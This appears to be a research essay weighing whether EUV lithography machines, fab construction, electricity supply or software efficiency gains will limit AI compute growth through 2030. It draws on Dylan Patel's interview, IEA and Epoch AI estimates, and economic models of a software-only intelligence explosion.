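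The machines are also getting faster. ASML raised the rated speed of its current model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, and the next model, due in early 2027, should reach 260. ASML has demonstrated a more powerful light source that should allow 330 by 2031. If real speeds rose in proportion, Patel's 75 would become 85 and later 108. These rates would apply mainly to new machines, so the average in 2030 would be lower. Owners can speed up old machines too. ASML (2026) reported strong sales of upgrades, many of them mainly software, that raise output with little downtime.

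The number of passes per gigawatt could rise or fall. Memory makers plan to switch around the end of the decade to a three-dimensional design that would store far more bits for each EUV pass, though they would have to refit their fabs first. But newer processes have tended to rely more on lithography, whose share of the cost of an advanced processor wafer has grown from 17 per cent around 2014 to about 30 per cent now.

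Several of these changes could happen together. With 600 machines and 60 per cent of their time going to AI, the ceiling is 106 gigawatts a year. With 860 machines running at 108 wafers an hour and 86 per cent of their time going to AI, it is 315 gigawatts. Even the low figure is five times what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. So EUV machines probably won't stop AI from growing in the next two or three years, and Patel agrees that other parts of the chip supply chain limit production more for now.

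The ceiling limits the gigawatts of chips, not the computation they can do. If performance per watt kept improving by 40 per cent a year, a gigawatt of chips made in 2030 would do nearly four times as much work as one made in 2026. AI's compute could therefore keep growing after its chip supply, measured in gigawatts, stopped growing.

### Why ASML cannot simply build more

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own complicated supply chain. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source. It drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it enough to give off extreme-ultraviolet light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus this light. Each mirror consists of many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the layers or the curvature can ruin it. Patel thinks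 each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year would take nearly 1,200. That is too few for mass production but a lot for work that Patel calls almost artisanal.

The other two parts hold the mask and the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times gravity, and each has to stop within a nanometre of the right place. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, all highly specialised. He compares them with the 100,000 or more people in the US electricity industry, which struggled to go from no growth to 2 per cent a year even though its equipment is much simpler.

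Suppliers have also been reluctant to expand, because past slumps made them wary of building for demand that may not appear. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for several years. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, about three years into the AI boom. Patel says each firm in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for, so distant suppliers, such as makers of lithography mirrors, plan for much less growth than AI companies forecast.

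This caution explains a good part of the slow growth, and it is starting to fade. ASML's customers now have long-term contracts with their own buyers, so they are ordering machines earlier. The 48 per cent increase from 44 machines in 2025 to 65 in 2026 is evidence that specialist work can expand quickly, though some of the increase may have come from slack in existing plants. The planned growth of 30 per cent a year is a better guide to what ASML thinks it can sustain, and it is much faster than Patel expected.

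### Could buyers pay for faster expansion?

The obvious reply to Patel is that EUV machines are cheap compared with the data centres that depend on them. He estimates that the 3.5 machines behind each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. The same machines also make another gigawatt of chips every year. If they last ten years, they support $500 billion of data centres, and their cost comes to $120 million per gigawatt. Tripling their price would then add only $240 million to each $50 billion project, or about half of one per cent.

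AI companies could therefore easily pay for new mirror plants, spare parts and trained staff years before they were needed. Patel suggests that someone could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then sell that right when everyone else noticed the shortage. Speculators did something similar with gas turbines. He doubts that ASML would agree, but his interviewer pointed out that the offer would at least show ASML how much demand there was.

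Patel also says that ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved, so its suppliers have seen little of the AI boom's profits. But ASML has agreed new prices with its main customers that will begin to take effect in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The new prices should give ASML more money and more reason to expand.

Extra spending can't add much capacity before 2028, because training people and building plants takes time. It could add much more by the early 2030s. The case for a hard EUV limit is therefore strongest for the late 2020s, and it depends on AI companies not having paid for more capacity early enough.

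### The time it takes to build a fab

New machines also need a fab to house them, which takes two to three years to build. A data centre usually takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in as little as eight months. Fabs take longer partly because they need cleanrooms, where the air has to be almost free of particles. In a modern cleanroom, fans replace all the air about every three seconds.

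For 2026 and 2027, Patel and his colleagues regard cleanroom space as a tighter limit than EUV machines. TSMC can't install enough equipment to meet demand because it hasn't finished the buildings, and memory makers that started late won't have important new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Some are adding space in other ways; Micron, a US memory maker, for example, bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chip.

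Construction delays differ from the EUV limit because a firm can start many buildings at once. If TSMC and its competitors began enough fabs in 2026, those fabs could all open in 2028 or 2029, and the machines inside them would then be in short supply. Patel therefore expects ASML to become the main constraint only towards the end of the decade.

### Falling back on older chips

Patel's interviewer suggested avoiding EUV altogether. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, used a 7 nm process, which can work with DUV machines alone. ASML expects to ship about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as EUV machines, and plans to expand both at the same rate. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the newer Blackwell chips perform just over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. The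 interviewer therefore wondered whether old fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Patel replied that raw speed makes old chips look better than they are. A large model runs across many chips at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used 160 to serve one of its models. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip fits fewer transistors, so the model has to be spread over more chips, and moving data takes more time. As evidence, he said that Blackwell is about 20 times faster than Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, when running certain large models at 100 tokens a second, although its raw speed is only two or three times as high.

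This example supports the interviewer at least as much as it does Patel. Patel noted that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain must have come from chip design, networking and software. A new 7 nm chip could use some of those improvements too. Patel accepts this and thinks buyers might eventually be desperate enough to try such a chip, though not on a large scale.

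Moving every processor to 7 nm, which doesn't require EUV, would little more than double the EUV ceiling, because memory needs EUV too. The memory for each gigawatt would still need roughly 0.9 million EUV passes, assuming the amount of memory stayed the same. Older chips also use more electricity per calculation, so relying on them would bring a power shortage closer.

### Other machines and new fab builders

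ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, print finer patterns than the standard ones. Chipmakers have reported that one High-NA pass can replace three ordinary ones and cut the related processing steps from about 100 to 10. Intel already uses High-NA in production, and Samsung plans to introduce it for memory in 2028. But TSMC does not expect to use it until 2030 or 2031, so it will do little to raise the limit on AI processor production before then.

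A different technology could in principle replace ASML's light source. Several companies want to use particle accelerators to produce extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light or X-rays for lithography. Patel thinks they could eventually disrupt the industry, but that a simple, easily mass-produced version is very unlikely by 2030. The history of EUV supports him, since ASML had working machines in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production. For the same reason, Patel expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them.

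Elon Musk has proposed a fab called TeraFab that would process a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. It was still a plan when Patel discussed it in March 2026. He thought Musk could probably build the cleanroom in a year or two, but not develop an advanced manufacturing process quickly, because TSMC took decades to learn how to combine the thousands of steps involved. Intel and Samsung have struggled to match TSMC despite their long experience.

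The TeraFab would also need EUV machines from ASML. A million wafers a month, at 20 EUV passes each, comes to 240 million passes a year. With Patel's figures for speed and uptime, that would take about 400 machines, more than all the world's chipmakers had combined when he spoke.

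## The case that software lets growth outrun both

AI could also grow for a time without more chips or power. If its software becomes three times as efficient, the same data centre can do three times as much AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider software the more pressing route to very fast progress, partly because a better model can be used for the research almost as soon as it is ready, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

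In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating while compute stays fixed. Current evidence suggests this is possible but far from certain. Returns to software research seem close to the level required. AI does not yet seem to speed up AI research enough, though its effect is growing. The larger doubt is whether AI researchers could keep making discoveries without more compute for experiments.

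### How efficiency feeds on itself

In the relation L = C × A, doubling software efficiency A doubles research labour L even if compute C stays fixed, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Two things work against this. Researchers duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as many of them get less than twice as much done, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Ord writes both effects into an equation from growth economics, which can be put this way:

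growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for duplication, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Replacing L with C × A gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and an explosion requires r to be above 1.

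Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. With the two values swapped, r is 0.67, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer, and progress slows. In the accelerating case, if the first doubling took a year, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Something would stop the acceleration before then. Ord thinks a likely cause is the minimum time needed for each pass through the loop, which would leave growth at a fast but steady exponential rate. A training run alone can now last three months or more.

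Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that r is probably above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

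In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) is less confident, estimating r at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. With the paper's values, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent of them. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The uncertainty came mostly from the speed of efficiency gains, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

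### Why experiments may need more compute

These estimates of r don't account for the most serious objection, which is that AI researchers need compute to train and test models to find out what works. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such firms now employ thousands. Research labour would therefore grow about a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same, and most of the new researchers might have to wait to test their ideas.

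How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula:

speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity. The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption. The table shows how many times faster software would improve as labour grows while K stays at 1.

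| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast software can progress, however many AI researchers there are. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows once it gets close to that limit. One estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress could never become more than about six times faster without more compute.

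### What four AI firms bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so the firms' response is evidence of how well one replaces the other. If the relative price of compute halves, a firm doubles its compute per employee when the elasticity is 1 and hardly changes it when the elasticity is near zero.

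Their baseline estimate is 2.58, so a firm would respond to the halved price by using six times as much compute per employee. If substitution is that easy, plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute. But the estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. At 0.89 there is a ceiling again, although with equal weights it is about 300 times the present speed.

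They then tried a version in which progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. The number of such experiments a firm can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. Better software leaves this number unchanged because it makes both kinds of compute more effective by the same proportion. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra AI researchers achieve nothing unless the firm can run more large experiments, so software could not outrun hardware.

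The data for this second result are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each firm's research compute, so they took the ratio from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every firm in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The error matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the firms knows whether it did.

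The baseline is also doubtful, because accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were the right description. I would not rely on either number, but the two results show that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought had argued a few months earlier that elasticities from other industries make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. With an elasticity of 0.71, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only sixfold. Forethought finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, use smaller models and optimise every part of the process. Manufacturers of washing machines, for example, have fewer ways to get more out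 of the same equipment.

The economic estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change. And they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a firm were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

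Forethought uses the past decade to argue that software progress doesn't depend on frontier experiments. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply, but software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence for a software-only explosion, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly over the same decade, and nobody has seen what happens when compute stops growing.

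Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 to 32 times faster, and compute becomes a serious limit only later. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software gains alone, made in under a year, could equal at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

Compute may also limit progress in a way that better experiments can't fix, because some new algorithms work well only in very large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

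capability = min (A, T) × T

If training compute, T, is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing until someone trains with more compute. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips and power to use them.

### When hardware falls behind

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a race between improving software and a slower supply of hardware. In the model, an AI of a given capability can run only if the available chips and power provide enough compute for it. Burtsev assumes that physical compute grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, doubling every 2.8 years, and that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI (an AI with broad human-level competence). Both numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

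The result depends on headroom, the available compute divided by what AGI needs, measured on the date when software alone would reach AGI. Hardware can support superintelligence after ln(100 / headroom) / 0.25 years. In the scenario Burtsev uses, software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence.

| Headroom | Hardware ready for superintelligence | When the cap binds |
|---|---|---|
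| 8 | After 10.1 years | Never |
| 2 | After 15.6 years | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| 0.75 | After 19.6 years | Before AGI |

The faster software improves, the sooner it reaches the hardware limit. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. Even with a headroom of eight, the hardware would be almost ten years behind.

The long delays come mainly from Burtsev's assumption that hardware grows slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes less than four years instead of eighteen. However, the model may understate the effect of a compute shortage. In the model, a shortage only stops people from running the better AI, but it would also slow the research that produces that AI if experiments were a bottleneck.

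### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to accelerating without more compute or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency, since both have been growing about threefold a year. AI progress can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent to that effort.

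The actual figure seems to be about 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit early in 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because engineers' work is only one of the inputs to research.

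They also think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate the benefit of the next model.

The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. If that were correct and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the reported 9 per cent would be above it. Their calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but it doesn't rule out that the loop soon will be, or already is.

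### Software saves chips and watts alike

More efficient software gets more work from the same chips and the same power, so it raises the chip limit and the power limit by the same factor. Suppose a firm has four gigawatts of power but only enough chips to use one. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it gets ten times as much AI labour, but it is still short of chips and three gigawatts go unused. Better performance per watt, by contrast, relieves only a power shortage.

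Some software gains won't reduce the need for chips and power equally. An AI model that needs less memory, for example, might ease a chip shortage somewhat more than a power shortage, because memory takes up nearly half of the EUV time needed to make the chips for each gigawatt of computing. None of the published models of a software explosion includes such differences.

A software explosion could still make the dispute less urgent. A hundredfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to almost seven doublings of compute, or nearly four years of growth at the current pace. AI labour could keep growing for that long even if fabs and power stations stopped expanding.

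But they probably wouldn't stop, because better software makes every chip more valuable, as it did for the old H100s, and so gives AI companies more reason to order chips and power. AI could also speed up hardware research and earn money to pay for new plants. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other research sectors. Growth in their simulation became infinite within six years, because progress in each sector helped the others and higher output paid for more research. In the real world, growth like that would need physical equipment, and whichever of chips or power was slower to expand would run short.

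## Which input is scarcer in 2026 and in the years to 2030

Buyers of AI computing are short of both chips and power in 2026. Shortages of memory and advanced wafers limit how many chips manufacturers can make, and slow grid connections restrict where those chips can run. Chips look like the tighter limit for most large buyers this year and probably through 2027. From 2028, which input is scarcer depends mainly on whether the power supply can grow much faster than it does now. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, the chips added in 2029 could need more electricity than the world now adds in a year.

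Forecasters disagree about whether chips or power will be scarcer. Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that access to power, rather than silicon, might be AI's bottleneck by 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, a Tom's Hardware article about the International Energy Agency's latest World Energy Outlook, likewise states that "the real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids." Patel, however, argued in March that the limit had moved back to chips, after packaging held AI back a few years ago and power did more recently.

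### Where chips are short

The clearest shortage is in memory. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, high-bandwidth memory became scarce within about six months and will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. Patel expects memory makers to double or triple their prices again. He says Nvidia, the largest customer of both TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, is negotiating three-year supply deals with memory makers.

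Advanced wafers are also in short supply, though the shortage affects some buyers much more than others. By Patel's account, Google raised its orders for its own AI chips several times in six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When Google later asked for more, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps add 5 to 10 per cent for 2026. Google therefore has data centres that it can't fill with its own chips, and buys Nvidia's instead. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data, but if he is right, Google had the buildings and the power before it had the chips.

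Nvidia avoided the problem by ordering from TSMC earlier and agreeing not to cancel. When TSMC checked with the makers of circuit boards and memory, it found that Nvidia had enough supply from them too. Patel's interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm wafers by 2027.

### Where power is short

Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The queue includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so many of the projects would add to the power supply rather than increase demand. The IEA estimates that new grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. Much of the delay therefore comes from how grid operators handle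 applications and how cautiously they use their existing lines.

New transmission lines can take longer to build than the data centres that need them. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and that transmission work can take three to five times longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer who needs a new long-distance line may therefore wait years for it after the data centre is finished.

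Many American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually from gas, but gas turbines also have a waiting list, and orders for them rose 70 per cent in 2025. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* lists the IEA's lead times as five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. By this measure power is the slower input, since a turbine ordered today would arrive after a chip factory begun today had opened. But a lead time mostly measures how many customers are already waiting, and buyers such as Google reserved their turbines well ahead.

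Few of the on-site power projects have got far. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, developers had proposed 70 gigawatts but were building only 5.6. Tom's Hardware later reported about 180 gigawatts planned or under construction in the United States, so proposals seem to be growing faster than construction. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030.

Not all of those gigawatts will reach the servers. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and it has to handle swings in AI servers' demand that can exceed half of their rated power within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable gas-fired supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. At that rate, 27 gigawatts of generators would support a load of only 16 to 21 gigawatts.

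Local opposition adds to the delays. The Week's *Data centers* reports that New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle is involved in. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control stop it from meeting a contract. Google also halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

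Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term. Not all of that shortfall is evidence of a power shortage, because some of the plans were never serious. First-time developers account for almost half of the American pipeline, and some of their projects would fail even with plenty of electricity.

The insurance broker Howden calculated that since 2000, data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 per cent a year and the US grid by 2 per cent. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports this as a tenfold shortfall, but the calculation compares growth rates, not amounts of power. Data centres made up about 5 per cent of US demand in 2025, so 19 per cent growth adds about 1 per cent to the country's total. A grid growing by 2 per cent could cover that if other users took less than half of the new supply.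 If the trend continued, though, by 2030 data centres would need about 12 per cent of what the whole grid supplied in 2025. AI data centres are also growing much faster than the 25-year average for all data centres.

### How to tell which shortage is worse

The price of renting AI chips by the hour rose about 30 per cent in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This confirms that compute that is installed and powered is scarce. It doesn't show whether chips or power is the scarcer input, because the rental price covers both.

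A more informative sign is that AI companies have signed contracts to keep using H100s, an older chip, for two or three more years at high prices. An H100 does far less work per watt than a new chip, so a company short only of power would switch off its H100s and use the electricity for newer chips. The contracts therefore suggest that companies can't get enough new chips. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and a data center built for H100s may not be able to cool newer chips.

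A power shortage should also leave new chips sitting in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running. The difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips start running three to six months after their sale, based on how long cloud companies take to install them, so it is not evidence that chips are waiting for electricity. *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimate, is meant to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has plugged them in.

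There is no good public count of chips sitting idle for lack of power. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in *The Week*, warns that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centres. Asa Fitch of *The Wall Street Journal* finds it curious that chipmakers haven't yet warned of a problem, and suggests they may not know how much construction is going ahead. Patel also says that data centre delays have kept several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the capacity they promised.

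For now, the evidence of a shortage is stronger for chips than for power, because the chip shortage affects nearly every large buyer at once, while power delays affect particular sites. Howden expects new factories to ease the chip shortage by late 2027 or early 2028. Most current chip orders are due before then, and new power stations would have to start opening in large numbers at about that time.

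### Why Patel expects the United States to find the power

Patel argues that even if there aren't enough of the most efficient gas turbines, AI companies can afford to use almost anything else. Only three companies make those turbines, and his interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that they could produce 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. AI companies can convert aircraft engines into turbines, or buy the piston engines that truck and ship manufacturers already know how to make. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Other options include fuel cells, solar panels with batteries, and smaller, less efficient turbines.

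SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment and has found that data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts of it. Patel expects each kind of equipment to provide tens of gigawatts, and all kinds together to provide hundreds. He thinks about half of new data-centre capacity will have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

Patel's other large source of power is the existing grid. Power companies build enough plants for the hottest days of the year, so some stand idle most of the year. Patel estimates that if batteries or rarely used backup plants covered those peaks, data centres could use about 200 gigawatts, or 20 per cent of the grid's capacity of roughly a terawatt. He admits that getting regulators to allow this would not be easy.

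*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a similar idea that needs fewer batteries. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times, the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. A data centre that runs constantly could make this cut by shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. It would lose very little computation, but operators would have to design machines and contracts that let them shut down on request, which few have done so far.

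Labour may be harder to replace than turbines. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, so building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000. The interviewer put the number of American electricians at 800,000. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He suggests building whole rows of servers in Asian factories, with the wiring and cooling already installed, so that workers on site have much less to connect.

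Patel expects hundreds of gigawatts from on-site and other new equipment, far more than the IEA, which expects no more than 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030. Part of the difference is that Patel also counts fuel cells, solar panels and orders that may never become working plants. The IEA's satellite images are better evidence of what developers have begun to build, and they show that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land. But piston engines and fuel cells arrive by truck, so a project could look like an empty field two years before it opened. Ostrovsky notes that Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

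Some AI companies are already paying for on-site generation. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas generators. At the $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt mentioned in Patel's interview, that would buy about 1 to 2.3 gigawatts, which is a lot for one company but far less than hundreds of gigawatts.

### Handmer's case for solar power

Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, agrees with Patel that chips are the main bottleneck but doubts that gas can support the expansion for long. In Dwarkesh Patel's *China is killing the US on energy*, a 2025 interview, he said that customers had already claimed nearly every gas turbine due before about 2030. Manufacturers could make more, but he thinks increasing production is expensive because of the inherently costly parts that spin fast at high temperatures.

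Handmer thinks gas was still a sensible choice for the first large AI data centres, because a developer in a hurry could rent turbines and connect them to a nearby pipeline. That works when the industry adds one gigawatt a year, but at 50 or 100 gigawatts a year, data centres would run out of turbines, transformers and grid capacity, and would compete with households for electricity. He therefore expects the largest users to build their own power plants, and most new supply to come from solar panels by the early 2030s.

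Solar panels have dozens of competing manufacturers, and their factories are easy to copy. Handmer thinks the United States is about five years behind China in making them but could build a complete supply chain in two years or less if it paid factories to expand tenfold. His interviewer objected that he often predicts what a country could do with wartime effort rather than what it probably will do. Handmer answered that panels would be a bargain for data centres even with a 200 per cent tariff on Chinese ones. He argued that AI companies care little about the price of power because a hundredfold increase would raise a $100 subscription only to about $110.

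The main difficulty with solar is supplying power at night, not price. Panels produce nothing then, and Ostrovsky notes that today's battery systems run down after a few hours. If panels average a quarter of their rated output over the year, and batteries can store enough to cover the gaps, one gigawatt of constant power takes four gigawatts of panels. Handmer said the United States was already on track to make 100 gigawatts of panels a year, which would supply 25 gigawatts around the clock. Dylan Patel expected the country to add roughly 20 gigawatts of servers in 2026, which would need about that much power once cooling and other losses are included. Keeping up with ten times as many chips would take ten times as many panels, plus the batteries.

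### How fast AI's need for power is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Performance per watt improves by about 40 per cent a year, so the electrical power needed by each quarter's chips grows by 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.8-fold a year.

The total stock has grown a little faster. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power tripled in 2025, so its need for electricity about doubled. The stock was still catching up with the surge in sales that began in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too.

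The next table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts for the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and multiplies it by 1.79 each year. The last column shows how much the world's average electricity supply would grow if it rose by 3.6 per cent every year, the rate that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts for 2026. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's demand, which implies an average world supply of about 3,600 gigawatts that year.

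| Year | Power to run all AI chips at year's end (GW) | Added during the year (GW) | Growth in world electricity supply (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | – |
| 2026 | 54 | 24 | 110 |
| 2027 | 96 | 42 | 115 |
| 2028 | 171 | 75 | 115 |
| 2029 | 305 | 134 | 120 |
| 2030 | 545 | 240 | 125 |

In 2026 the new chips need about a fifth of the world's additional electricity. By 2029 they need more than all of it, and by 2030 nearly twice the additional supply. The 240 gigawatts of demand added in 2030 is close to Patel's limit on chip production, since his 200 gigawatts of servers would draw about 250 with cooling and losses. If the trend continued, AI would reach the limit on EUV machines only about a year after its new demand exceeded the normal growth in the world's power supply.

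The table probably overstates the need for power, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power all the time. Data centres as a whole seem to use much less than their capacity. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of 55 gigawatts, while Tom's Hardware reports that their total capacity is now 120 gigawatts. If AI chips also averaged 46 per cent of their maximum, those added in 2030 would need 110 gigawatts, a little less than the growth in world supply. AI data centres probably run closer to full capacity than that, because compute is scarce.

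The starting figure of 30 gigawatts is also uncertain. It assumes that a data centre draws 2.5 times as much power as its chips, but Epoch AI elsewhere puts the ratio at roughly 2. Using 2 would lower every figure for AI in the table by a fifth and delay each result by about five months.

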